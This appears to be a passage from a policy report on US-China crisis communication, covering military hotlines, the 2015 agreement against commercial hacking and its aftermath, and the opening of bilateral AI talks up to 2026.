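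In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force. The United States had also put off talks the day before the shootdown, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing.

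None of these silences led to fighting. In 2001 diplomats settled on a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death, and in 2023 Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. But neither government had reason to fear an attack within the hour in any of the three cases. A week's delay did limited harm after Belgrade, but it could do far more if one side had lost contact with its satellites and did not know why.

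### A call that got through

In October 2020, the Chinese side feared a US attack. The South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* describes unfounded rumours that the Trump administration was planning to attack islands in the South China Sea. Collin Koh, a security researcher in Singapore, told the newspaper of speculation in China that Trump might provoke an incident to improve his chances of re-election.

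Officials from both militaries met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020 for the first session of a new Crisis Communications Working Group. According to a Pentagon statement carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020), they agreed that they needed ways to communicate quickly in a crisis and should review each crisis afterwards. The meeting evidently did not reassure Chinese officials. On 30 October General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called General Li Zuocheng, head of the PLA's joint staff, and told him that the United States was not about to attack. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, to say that the American government was stable.

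A book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa made the calls public in September 2021. Several Republicans accused Milley of going behind the president's back. Milley told the Senate that intelligence had shown the Chinese were alarmed, that the defence secretary's office knew about the calls, and that his job had been to lower the tension.

A government planning a surprise attack would have offered the same reassurance, so Milley's words alone gave Li little reason to believe them. But Chinese commanders could compare them with what they saw, since an attack would have required American forces to move into position. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much Li believed. Milley thought a second call was necessary ten weeks later, which suggests that the first had not permanently removed Chinese fears of an attack, or that the riot had revived them.

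Li took the call when Beijing badly wanted to know what Washington intended. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, the Americans wanted to talk, either to explain themselves or to get their crew back, while Chinese leaders were angry and had little to learn from answering. These cases are all consistent with Beijing answering when it wants information, but they are too few to prove a rule.

### Talks as a reward

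Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Two days later China cancelled talks between theatre commanders (who run operations in a region), the yearly defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. It also suspended co-operation on climate change and illegal drugs. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* states that Beijing suspended "the hotline", but the Chinese announcement named only meetings. Both telephone lines stayed in place, though Beijing could decline to use them, as it did over the balloon.

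Washington also broke off military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and they had not regained their earlier closeness when the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* reviewed them. In recent years, though, China has usually been the one to break them off. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) concludes that Beijing uses military talks to punish or reward the United States and does not value them as a way to keep the peace.

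Suspending talks has some force as a signal because China gives up a chance to hear what American commanders are thinking and accepts a higher risk of accidents near its own coast. According to the same Pentagon report, Beijing pressed for working-level contacts in 2024 because they helped it gauge American intentions. But the signal also depends on Washington wanting the talks more than Beijing does. Each time American officials complain publicly about an unanswered call, they confirm that Washington will mind being refused again.

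Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The top officers of the two militaries spoke in December, and defence policy talks followed in January 2024. Calls between theatre commanders took longer. When Austin met the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in May 2024, the Pentagon said the calls would resume "in the coming months". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke to the head of China's Southern Theatre Command in September, ten months after the presidents' agreement.

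Contacts partly froze again in late 2024. The PLA turned down a meeting with Austin in November and ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet the crisis working group met in October, and the MMCA held a working group and its main session in November. Beijing had cancelled the experts' meetings in protest in 2022, but this time it withheld contact between ministers and generals and let the experts keep meeting. The American navy had made a similar distinction at its 1980 review with the Soviets. If Beijing keeps to this practice, political quarrels will do less damage to safety at sea.

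On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. It told the United States beforehand. The Pentagon called the notice a step in the right direction and asked for a regular arrangement. Japan said it had received no notice of the missile. China has had a launch-notice agreement with Russia since 2009 but none with the United States, so it chose whom to tell and how early.

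### Why Beijing takes so long

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party and takes orders from the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister, the natural counterpart for an American defence secretary, does not command troops. A theatre commander does, but shares authority with a political commissar, an officer who represents the party. A separate office of the commission handles contacts with foreign militaries. None of these people can say much to an American caller without permission.

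After an incident, the unit involved reports up its own chain of command. The commission and the foreign ministry then have to agree on what happened, and the top leaders have to agree on what position to take. No one has the authority to speak to the Americans until then. It is safer for a general to leave an earlier call unanswered, because what he says might contradict the position the leaders later adopt, which is a serious mistake in a system that puts loyalty first.

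The first report of an incident also comes from the people with the most reason to slant it. In 2001 the other Chinese pilot at the scene said the EP-3 had swerved into Wang's fighter, and China's government adopted his account. The American crew said Wang had flown too close. After Beijing had publicly committed to the pilot's account, talking to Prueher could only have complicated matters.

Some of the delay may be deliberate. According to the Pentagon's summary, PLA writings on "war control" call for managing the timing, pace and scale of escalation. A commander with that training may see a few hours of silence as a way to keep the initiative, while an American would see it as a failure of the system.

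For Washington, this makes a Chinese silence hard to interpret. In the hospital network example, silence was suspicious only because innocent governments usually sent word. If China stays silent 95% of the time after both accidents and attacks, its silence doesn't help Washington tell them apart. An American president who doesn't know this record might read too much into twelve hours without an answer. The simplest fix would be a standing order that lets a Chinese duty officer acknowledge a message and confirm basic facts, such as whether a crew is alive, before the leaders have agreed on a response. The AI incident channel will face the same problem.

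### The Chinese objection

Chinese officials have a considered argument for keeping crisis channels weak. According to American accounts, they have compared these channels to seat belts for a speeding driver. The argument has three independent premises.

*Channels make close surveillance safer, and so encourage it.* The risk of a collision is one of the few things that discourage American aircraft and ships from watching China's coast. A channel that keeps a collision from becoming a crisis makes that risk less serious. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's then defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away, and advised other countries to "mind your own business". The two militaries still describe the problem differently at their safety talks. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) announced a session in Shanghai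 as an effort to reduce unsafe and unprofessional actions by the PLA. A year later, after a session in Hawaii, the Chinese side condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026).

The United States replies that the flights will happen anyway. For the Chinese premise to hold, a channel would have to increase flights enough to outweigh the harm it prevents. Suppose the United States flies *N* missions a year, each with a chance *p* of a collision that does harm *L*. The expected harm is *N* × *p* × *L*. If a channel reduces the harm from each collision by a share *s*, total expected harm rises only if the number of missions grows by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − *s*). A channel that halves the harm from each collision would make matters worse only if flights more than doubled, while one that cuts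 it by a fifth would do so if flights rose by more than a quarter.

The record contains no evidence of an effect that large. The United States flew such missions for decades before it had any channel to Beijing, and it kept flying them during the suspension of 2022 and 2023. The Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous Chinese interceptions of its aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. Those interceptions did not stop the flights either, though pilots on both sides risked another collision like the one near Hainan. American officials said that such interceptions became less frequent after contacts resumed. Beijing may have ordered the change as part of the same improvement in relations, so it can't be attributed entirely to the talks.

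Beijing argues that trust should come before technical arrangements. It has long listed obstacles that it wants removed before military relations can be sound, above all American arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance off China's coast. On this view, technical arrangements between states that distrust each other mean little, and they let Washington look responsible while it continues to do harm. The United States replies that rivals most need a direct line when trust is low.

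The cases mostly support the American view that military channels can work without trust. Clinton and Jiang opened their line during a friendly period, but it went unanswered a year later. Li took Milley's call in 2020, when relations were at their worst for decades. China gave notice of its missile test two months before it refused to let its minister meet Austin. The Chinese side can fairly reply that Beijing did stop talking whenever trust collapsed, so arrangements without trust do not last. But Beijing chose to stop talking each time, and the PLA's behaviour in late 2024 shows that it can choose otherwise.

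*Opacity protects the weaker side.* The Pentagon reports that the PLA sees itself as militarily weaker than the United States. If Washington does not know exactly what capabilities China has or where China would fight, it must leave a wide margin. Clear answers would let US forces go right up to the point where China would fight. The US Navy reasoned in much the same way when it refused to give the Soviets a fixed distance in metres, so the reasoning is neither foolish nor unique to China.

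The case for secrecy justifies withholding missile numbers, but it is a poor reason not to answer the telephone. A Chinese officer who confirms that a crew has landed safely reveals nothing about war plans. Uncertainty can also endanger the weaker side, because an opponent who cannot read a signal may assume the worst, and the weaker side would suffer more in the war that followed. Beijing's advance notice of its intercontinental missile launch over the Pacific suggests that it accepts this for at least one kind of event, since an unannounced launch would have been especially dangerous.

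Chinese opinion on these questions varies. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told the South China Morning Post in 2020 that American pressure made miscalculation more likely and that the two militaries therefore needed proper channels even more. He made the same case in November 2026 in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### A memorandum without a signature

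By 2026 the Chinese government was asking for a new channel, but the American government was hesitating. Relations had begun to improve on 31 October 2025, when the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Malaysia. They agreed to set up military channels, although several already existed. At defence policy talks that December, the American side backed "a wider range of military-to-military communications", according to the Pentagon's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Hegseth went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026.

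Around the start of September, Paparo met General Yang Zhibin in Victoria, Canada. Yang leads the Eastern Theatre Command, which would do most of China's fighting in a war over Taiwan. The Tribune's *US PACOM commander advances regional security ties* reports that this was their first meeting in person and that they discussed keeping communication open between senior commanders. Yang would handle an accident near Taiwan, so he matters more in a crisis than most of the officials the Pentagon usually meets.

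After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". American summaries of the summit did not mention the memorandum, as Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* noted.

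Officials took up the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November, at a meeting of the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. China's defence ministry described it as the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The group first met in October 2020, and the Pentagon recorded a second meeting in October 2024. Diário de Notícias wrongly reported that the group was created after the September summit and that this was its first meeting, and UA.News also called it the first. The error probably arose because the group had not met since the memorandum was announced. The Pentagon called the group "annual" in a statement published in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), but it has met only four times in six years, with a four-year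 gap after the first meeting.

The militaries had not signed the memorandum by early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that differing views inside the American administration were slowing work on it. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, according to unnamed sources in ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026). One source said that Beijing was keen, but the Americans could not decide whether to commit to anything ambitious enough to be even minimally useful. The Shenzhen summit in November did not resolve this. Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms at the summit, and the two governments promised an action plan for the relationship. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens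 his hand* (2026) found no details or timeline for the plan.

The existing arrangements are narrow. Experts cited by Kommersant think that the MMCA and similar mechanisms suit chance collisions at sea or in the air but would be inadequate in a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. A Pentagon director for China and a Chinese senior colonel led the November delegations, and neither could speak for a president in an emergency. A memorandum that only promised more meetings at that level would not solve the problem of 2001. To improve on the present lines, it would have to name officers with authority to reply, require them to acknowledge messages within a set time, and keep that requirement in force when Beijing or Washington suspends all other contacts.

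## Did the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking change behaviour?

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security firms found far less Chinese hacking in 2016 than in 2013, but most of the drop came before the agreement. American pressure and Xi's reforms probably explain more of the drop than the agreement does. In 2018 the United States accused China of breaking the agreement, and the regular talks that came with it had already stopped.

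The dialogue and hotline that came with the promise not to steal are confidence-building measures in the narrow sense, but the promise itself is not, because it limits what each state may do.

### From indictment to agreement

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398, a PLA unit in Shanghai. China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded and unprofessional. In April the two governments agreed to set up a cyber working group, which first met in July. By then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked documents about American hacking. The leaks made it harder for Washington to press Beijing, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant.

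On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking companies that included U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Westinghouse. It had never before charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. China responded by suspending the working group. Washington therefore lost its main forum for discussing the subject over a case it had little hope of bringing to trial.

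In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and firms behind serious hacking. Press leaks that summer suggested the White House was about to use the order against Chinese companies, according to Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit on 24 September, and new sanctions would have spoiled the visit. Early that month he sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to Washington for several days of talks. The presidents announced the agreement on 25 September.

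### What the two governments promised

Under the agreement's central term, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither state will carry out or "knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property in order to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Each side also promised to answer promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would review those answers twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, and officials could use a hotline to escalate problems with a request.

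The agreement does not forbid ordinary espionage. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently taken the records of 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. The Obama administration treated this as legitimate spying, which the United States also does. The agreement does not address planting software in another country's power grid for use in a war. It comes closest where the two governments welcome a UN expert report on how states should behave in cyberspace.

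The American distinction between spying for the state and spying for companies was new to Beijing. Days before the summit, Xi still described commercial theft and the hacking of government networks in Seattle as the same kind of crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015) describes the pledge as China's first apparent acceptance of the distinction, and notes that the two governments published the cyber terms separately but in identical words. China signed a similar agreement with Britain a month later, and the G20 group of large economies adopted the same norm in November.

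The wording of the central term makes a breach hard to prove. A government can deny that it "knowingly" supported a contractor, and an accuser has to show what the thief meant to do with the files. Stolen plans for a navigation system, for example, could help either a missile designer or a car maker. American and Soviet negotiators left a similar gap in 1972 when they failed to define a "heavy" missile.

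### What FireEye counted

FireEye's study covers 72 hacker groups from early 2013 to mid-2016. Its analysts believed the groups were in China or worked for Chinese state interests. Drawing on investigations at hacked organisations and FireEye's monitoring of its customers' networks, the analysts found 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. The United States had 182 of them, and 25 other countries had the remaining 80.

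FireEye also published a chart of activity by month without printing the values, and readers have described it differently. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports a fall from 60 compromises in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) gives a peak of just over 70 attacks a month in September 2013 and 10 a month by the start of September 2015. The numbers are compatible because they refer to different dates, but the magazine is mistaken in calling them "attacks a month". FireEye labels the chart *active* compromises, so an intrusion that lasted from January to June appears in it six times. FireEye's total of 262 confirms this, since the hackers would have reached it in less than five months at 60 new intrusions a month.

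The chart therefore shows how many networks the hackers were inside at once, which depends on two things:

active compromises ≈ new compromises per month × average stay in months.

The count would also have fallen if American companies had removed intruders sooner, even without any change in China. Faster detection may account for part of the fall from 60 to fewer than 10, but probably not for most of it. To explain the whole fall, the average intruder's stay would have had to shrink to less than a sixth of its earlier length.

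The national-security blog emptywheel also pointed out that companies may call FireEye in months or years after a hack begins, so the chart's figures for the latest months could still rise. It criticised FireEye for not showing where the decline had taken place. The count mixes companies with government bodies, which the agreement did not protect from spying, so even a large fall in the total would not show how much commercial theft remained.

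American intelligence chiefs, who had their own sources, reported the same trend. The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, testified in April 2016 that hacking from China had declined, and John Brennan of the CIA said much the same that summer. The White House was more cautious. A senior official cited in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) said the government was not yet ready to declare that China was fully complying.

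Some hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In spring 2016, three of them broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group spent months inside an American technology company's network and gathered files on navigation software, apparently to steal them. FireEye could not tell whether the files would serve the Chinese military or a Chinese company.

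### Why did the hacking fall?

According to FireEye, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By the start of September 2015, the count had fallen to about 10. Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, told MIT Technology Review that Beijing could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction.

Mid-2014 is also just after the indictment of the five officers. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, told Reuters that the indictment had contributed to the fall, along with embarrassment over his company's 2013 report and the later threat of sanctions. The timing fits, though Mandia was partly crediting his own company's work. Chinese domestic politics is another possible explanation with similar timing.

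Xi had been campaigning against corruption since he took power in late 2012, and he was particularly strict about officers who ran businesses on the side. Some of the hacking may have been a side business of this kind. The indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that China kept to the agreement because it was trying to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. If he is right, Xi gave up little in Washington, since the losses fell on the units and companies that had been trading in stolen secrets.

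The PLA's reorganisation came too late to have started the decline. China created the Strategic Support Force, which brought the military's hackers under one command, on 31 December 2015. Earlier steps towards central control may have contributed to it, such as the party group on internet security that Xi set up in February 2014 and chaired.

Perhaps the hackers became harder to detect. Mandiant had earlier identified some of them partly because they carelessly logged into personal Facebook accounts through the PLA's hacking network. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute thinks China moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which hackers took everything and sorted it later, to more precise theft. A later court case supports the suspicion that hacking continued unnoticed. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men who, they said, had worked with China's Ministry of State Security.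 Since about 2014, the men's group had allegedly been breaking into firms that manage other companies' computers and using that access to reach the clients. If so, the campaign continued throughout the decline that FireEye recorded.

Better concealment is unlikely to explain the whole drop in detected theft. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, accepts that his company, FireEye, may have missed some intrusions, but argues that theft on the old scale could not have continued without any victim or security firm noticing. The Russian company Kaspersky also reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. A purge of corrupt officers would not by itself have caused this increase, so someone in authority had probably changed the hackers' targets.

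The decline in hacking began a year before the sanctions threat, so the threat cannot explain it. The threat may explain the further drop in the weeks before Xi's visit, although FireEye suspected that Beijing only wanted to avoid bad publicity during the summit. It is also the best explanation for why China signed an agreement at all. Xi wanted a successful visit, and Washington could hold off on sanctions in return for an agreement.

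A simple inequality shows what the threat depended on. Let *G* be what a government gains from theft, *q* the chance that the victim detects it and identifies the thief, *s* the chance that the victim then imposes sanctions, and *C* their cost. Theft does not pay if

*q* × *s* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gain from theft (*G*) is 10, the cost of being punished (*C*) is 50 and the chance of being identified (*q*) is 0.8. If the thief puts the chance of sanctions after being identified (*s*) at 0.5, the expected cost is 20, which exceeds the gain, so theft is not worthwhile. If it puts that chance at 0.1, the expected cost is only 4 and theft is worthwhile. Mandiant's report raised *q*, and Obama's order and the leaks that followed it raised *s*. The agreement itself raised neither, though it may have raised *C* a little because any later theft would also break a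 promise.

The best evidence that the agreement had an effect of its own comes from an internal FireEye study that Porter describes. Chinese hackers had been stealing from Western companies that did genetic research, a priority in China's five-year plan. After September 2015, FireEye saw a "dramatic decrease" in these thefts. Porter gives no figures, and the summit, the sanctions threat and the agreement all came within a few weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. The agreement probably confirmed a change already under way and may have extended it to fields where Beijing would have preferred to keep stealing.

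### Security firms as inspectors

The agreement does not provide for verification. Porter argues that private security firms in effect verified compliance by publishing what they saw. An intelligence agency that publishes evidence may reveal how it was collected, whereas a security firm's evidence comes largely from its customers. One such firm, FireEye, had more than half of the 500 largest American companies as customers and devices in more than 67 countries. Because hackers reuse tools, servers and people across victims, a firm with many customers can often link separate intrusions to one group.

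Published trends also make a single incident easier to judge. Three weeks after the agreement, security companies reported new attacks on drug makers. If those reports had been the only news, members of Congress could have used them to demand sanctions. Porter thinks FireEye's evidence of a broad decline helped keep unclear cases like this from dominating the debate.

FireEye, which sells protection against hackers, reported a steep fall in Chinese hacking. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity. Its report is more believable because it went against the company's commercial interest in exaggerating the threat.

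But firms are much better at showing a trend than at proving a violation of the agreement. They can see that someone broke in, and often who, but they may not know which files the intruder copied. They almost never learn how the files were used, which determines whether the agreement was violated. Porter himself says that private firms should inform governments and let governments make any accusations.

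The arrangement was also one-sided, because FireEye is American and Beijing has no more reason to trust its findings than Washington has to trust a Chinese firm's. Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who says that a group called NightEagle operates from the United States and steals from Chinese semiconductor and AI companies. If an American agency were passing such material to American firms, it would be breaking the 2015 promise. The two governments have no source on such hacking that both accept. A fairer system would need firms from both countries, or from neither, to examine the same evidence.

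### How the promise lapsed

The two governments held the dialogue in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. An undersecretary, Suzanne Spaulding, led the American side in June because the Secretary of Homeland Security had pulled out after the mass shooting in Orlando. At the third round, the ministers recommended holding the dialogue once a year instead of twice. In April 2017, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a successor with a wider agenda. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* records its only session, on 4 October 2017. The two sides reaffirmed the 2015 terms, but cybersecurity was now one topic alongside deportations, drugs and fugitives. They also spoke of another round in 2018, which never took place.

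In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still supporting the theft of business secrets from American networks, which became part of the case for the tariffs Trump imposed that summer. In November a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. When prosecutors announced the charges against the two men that December, the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the hacking violated China's promise, but Beijing denied the accusation.

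The Trump administration had a motive to accuse China because the two countries were in a trade war. But Britain and several other allies, which were not imposing tariffs over the hacking, also blamed China for the campaign against firms that manage other companies' computer systems. The trade war may also have weakened China's promise. The threat of a penalty restrains a government only if it can avoid the penalty by behaving well, and by late 2018 Chinese exports already faced heavy US tariffs, mostly for other reasons.

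### Intrusions that the agreement did not cover

The two best-known Chinese hacking campaigns of recent years did not involve stealing trade secrets. In one, known as Volt Typhoon, hackers entered the networks of American ports, water utilities, airports and power companies. American officials believe the PLA wanted access it could use to cause damage in a war. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, the hackers stayed inside the American electric grid for 300 days in 2023. In the other, Salt Typhoon, hackers used their access to telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to spy on the calls and texts of senior officials and politicians.

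Officials from both countries discussed the campaigns at a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal article *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) revealed the meeting the following April. Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, led the American side, which included officials from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Americans largely set Salt Typhoon aside because their own agencies do similar spying. They said China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to establish access to civilian infrastructure, or how readily the United States would treat this as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted Xi and other leaders knew everything the hackers were doing.

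Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the infrastructure hacking was a result of American military support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans took this as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a war over the island. But no Chinese official said outright that China was responsible, so "admitted" in SecurityWeek's headline is too strong. The American delegation already believed that China was guilty and may have mistaken a complaint about Taiwan for a confession. However, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told the Journal that a Chinese official would be unlikely to say even that much without orders from the top. Asked about the meeting, the Chinese embassy accused the United States of using cybersecurity to slander China.

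If the Americans understood Wang correctly, he was making a threat, and the meeting did what a CBM is meant to do by making China's intentions clearer. But it did not remove the danger of a mistake. Porter notes that hackers inside an energy company may be spying, preparing for war or seeking political leverage, and the victim often cannot tell which. An American government that discovered such access during a crisis over Taiwan might conclude that an attack had begun.

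### Did anyone use the hotline?

The two governments took more than a year to get from agreeing on the hotline to jointly announcing its launch.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | Presidents agree to set up a hotline |
| December 2015 | Ministers put off its scope and procedures to the next meeting |
| June 2016 | The two sides agree on a work plan and a test |
| August 2016 | China's police ministry reports that the line is working |
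| December 2016 | Ministers welcome its launch and promise regular reviews |
| October 2017 | The successor dialogue keeps the line |

*Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016) says both sides would "continue to use" the hotline, which suggests they had already used it, if only for tests. But neither that joint summary nor the one from October 2017 names an incident that the hotline helped to settle. There is also no public sign that either government used it over Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon.

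*Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch and Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson* describes the hotline set up under the agreement as a way to handle urgent problems that officials had failed to resolve by other means. In practice this meant chasing unanswered requests for help with investigations rather than managing crises. *Consensus reached on cybercrime* (Chen, 2015) reports that ministers and vice-ministers could speak on it directly, which gave it more authority than most of the military channels. But it connected the US Department of Homeland Security with China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and could have fraudsters arrested but could not order PLA hackers out of an American water company's network. The list of participants in the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015)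 includes China's Ministry of State Security but neither the PLA nor the Pentagon.

The wider dialogue did produce routine police work. The ministers agreed on what a request for help should contain and how quickly to answer it. In April 2016 officials talked through an imaginary case in a tabletop exercise, and The Diplomat's *China US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reports that they planned another. They also kept a joint status report on cases, with an emphasis on hacking and online fraud. This police work was the easiest part of the agreement to carry out because both governments want to catch fraudsters.

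### Where cyber talks stand in 2026

The United States has lately been less willing to threaten sanctions. Late in 2025 it shelved plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon because it did not want to upset a trade truce, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*. In 2015, by contrast, Obama had used an approaching summit to make a threat of sanctions more effective. The value of *s* in the inequality had therefore fallen, and Beijing could learn this from press reports.

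Trump raised the infrastructure hacking with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and Xi raised American attacks on China. "We spy like hell on them, too," Trump told reporters on the flight home, according to NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them*. The American delegation in Geneva had tried to distinguish spying, which both sides do, from preparing to sabotage civilian services, and Trump's remark blurred that distinction. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* warns that his comments may have added to the uncertainty.

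*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish 2026) proposes a clearer rule: the United States would not tolerate any access, whatever the intruder's purpose, to systems such as water plants that have no intelligence value and are useful to an intruder only for harming civilians. This would avoid the worst drafting problem of the 2015 agreement, because an accuser would need to prove only that the intruder was there. Vish adds that Washington must then punish every violation, whatever else is happening between the two countries. She notes that President Biden threatened Russia in 2021 over the criminal gangs it sheltered, but then became occupied with the war in Ukraine and never carried out the threat.

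Washington would presumably have to accept the same rule. China accuses the NSA of breaking into its National Time Service Center and preparing to disrupt it, and says the United States has never replied. In March 2026 a Chinese journalist asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search the country's power grids for weaknesses (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). If the United States wants to keep such options open, it cannot easily demand that China give them up.

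Public accusations have continued. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains that it linked to a company in Nanjing. The department said the company's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA (The Indian Express, *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*). Two days later it corrected its announcement. The first version listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the hackers' victims, while the second called them targets and said that only some had been breached (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). With a working channel, American officials could have shown Beijing their evidence privately and perhaps caught the error before publishing it. Instead, the public correction helped anyone in Beijing who wanted to dismiss the whole case.

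In October China's foreign ministry urged the United States to deal with cyber risks through "equal-footed dialogue", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026). But neither government has announced that it will revive the ministerial dialogue. The September 2026 summit produced agreements on AI incidents and military crises but no general forum on hacking, although American officials had wanted to discuss AI-driven cyber threats in the AI talks.

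In January 2026 British and Chinese security officials set up a Cyber Dialogue, which Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) describes as a place to discuss deterrence in private and prevent escalation. It includes a direct line between senior officials for incidents in progress. The officials involved did not expect it to stop Chinese hacking, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and China reach out across cyber no-man's land*, and Britain had sanctioned two Chinese companies for hacking in December 2025. Unlike the 2015 agreement, the forum involves no Chinese promise to change conduct. Because it includes security officials, it is better suited to a case like Volt Typhoon than a line between police ministries is.

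## What have the two governments agreed about AI since 2023?

The United States and China have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither government has published a text. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another session on it until September 2026, 28 months later.

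The talks and the incident channel do not limit either country's technology, but the pledges about human control restrict, at least a little, what a government may do with its own systems, as the 2015 promise on commercial hacking did.

### Woodside and Geneva

In early November 2023, the United States and China signed an international declaration on the dangers of advanced AI at a summit in Britain. Two weeks later, on 15 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials would hold talks on the subject. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting a line between the two capitals for AI emergencies. The governments agreed on one nearly three years later.

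US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden administration wanted to discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. They said the Chinese officials treated this risk as almost theoretical and moved on to US export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

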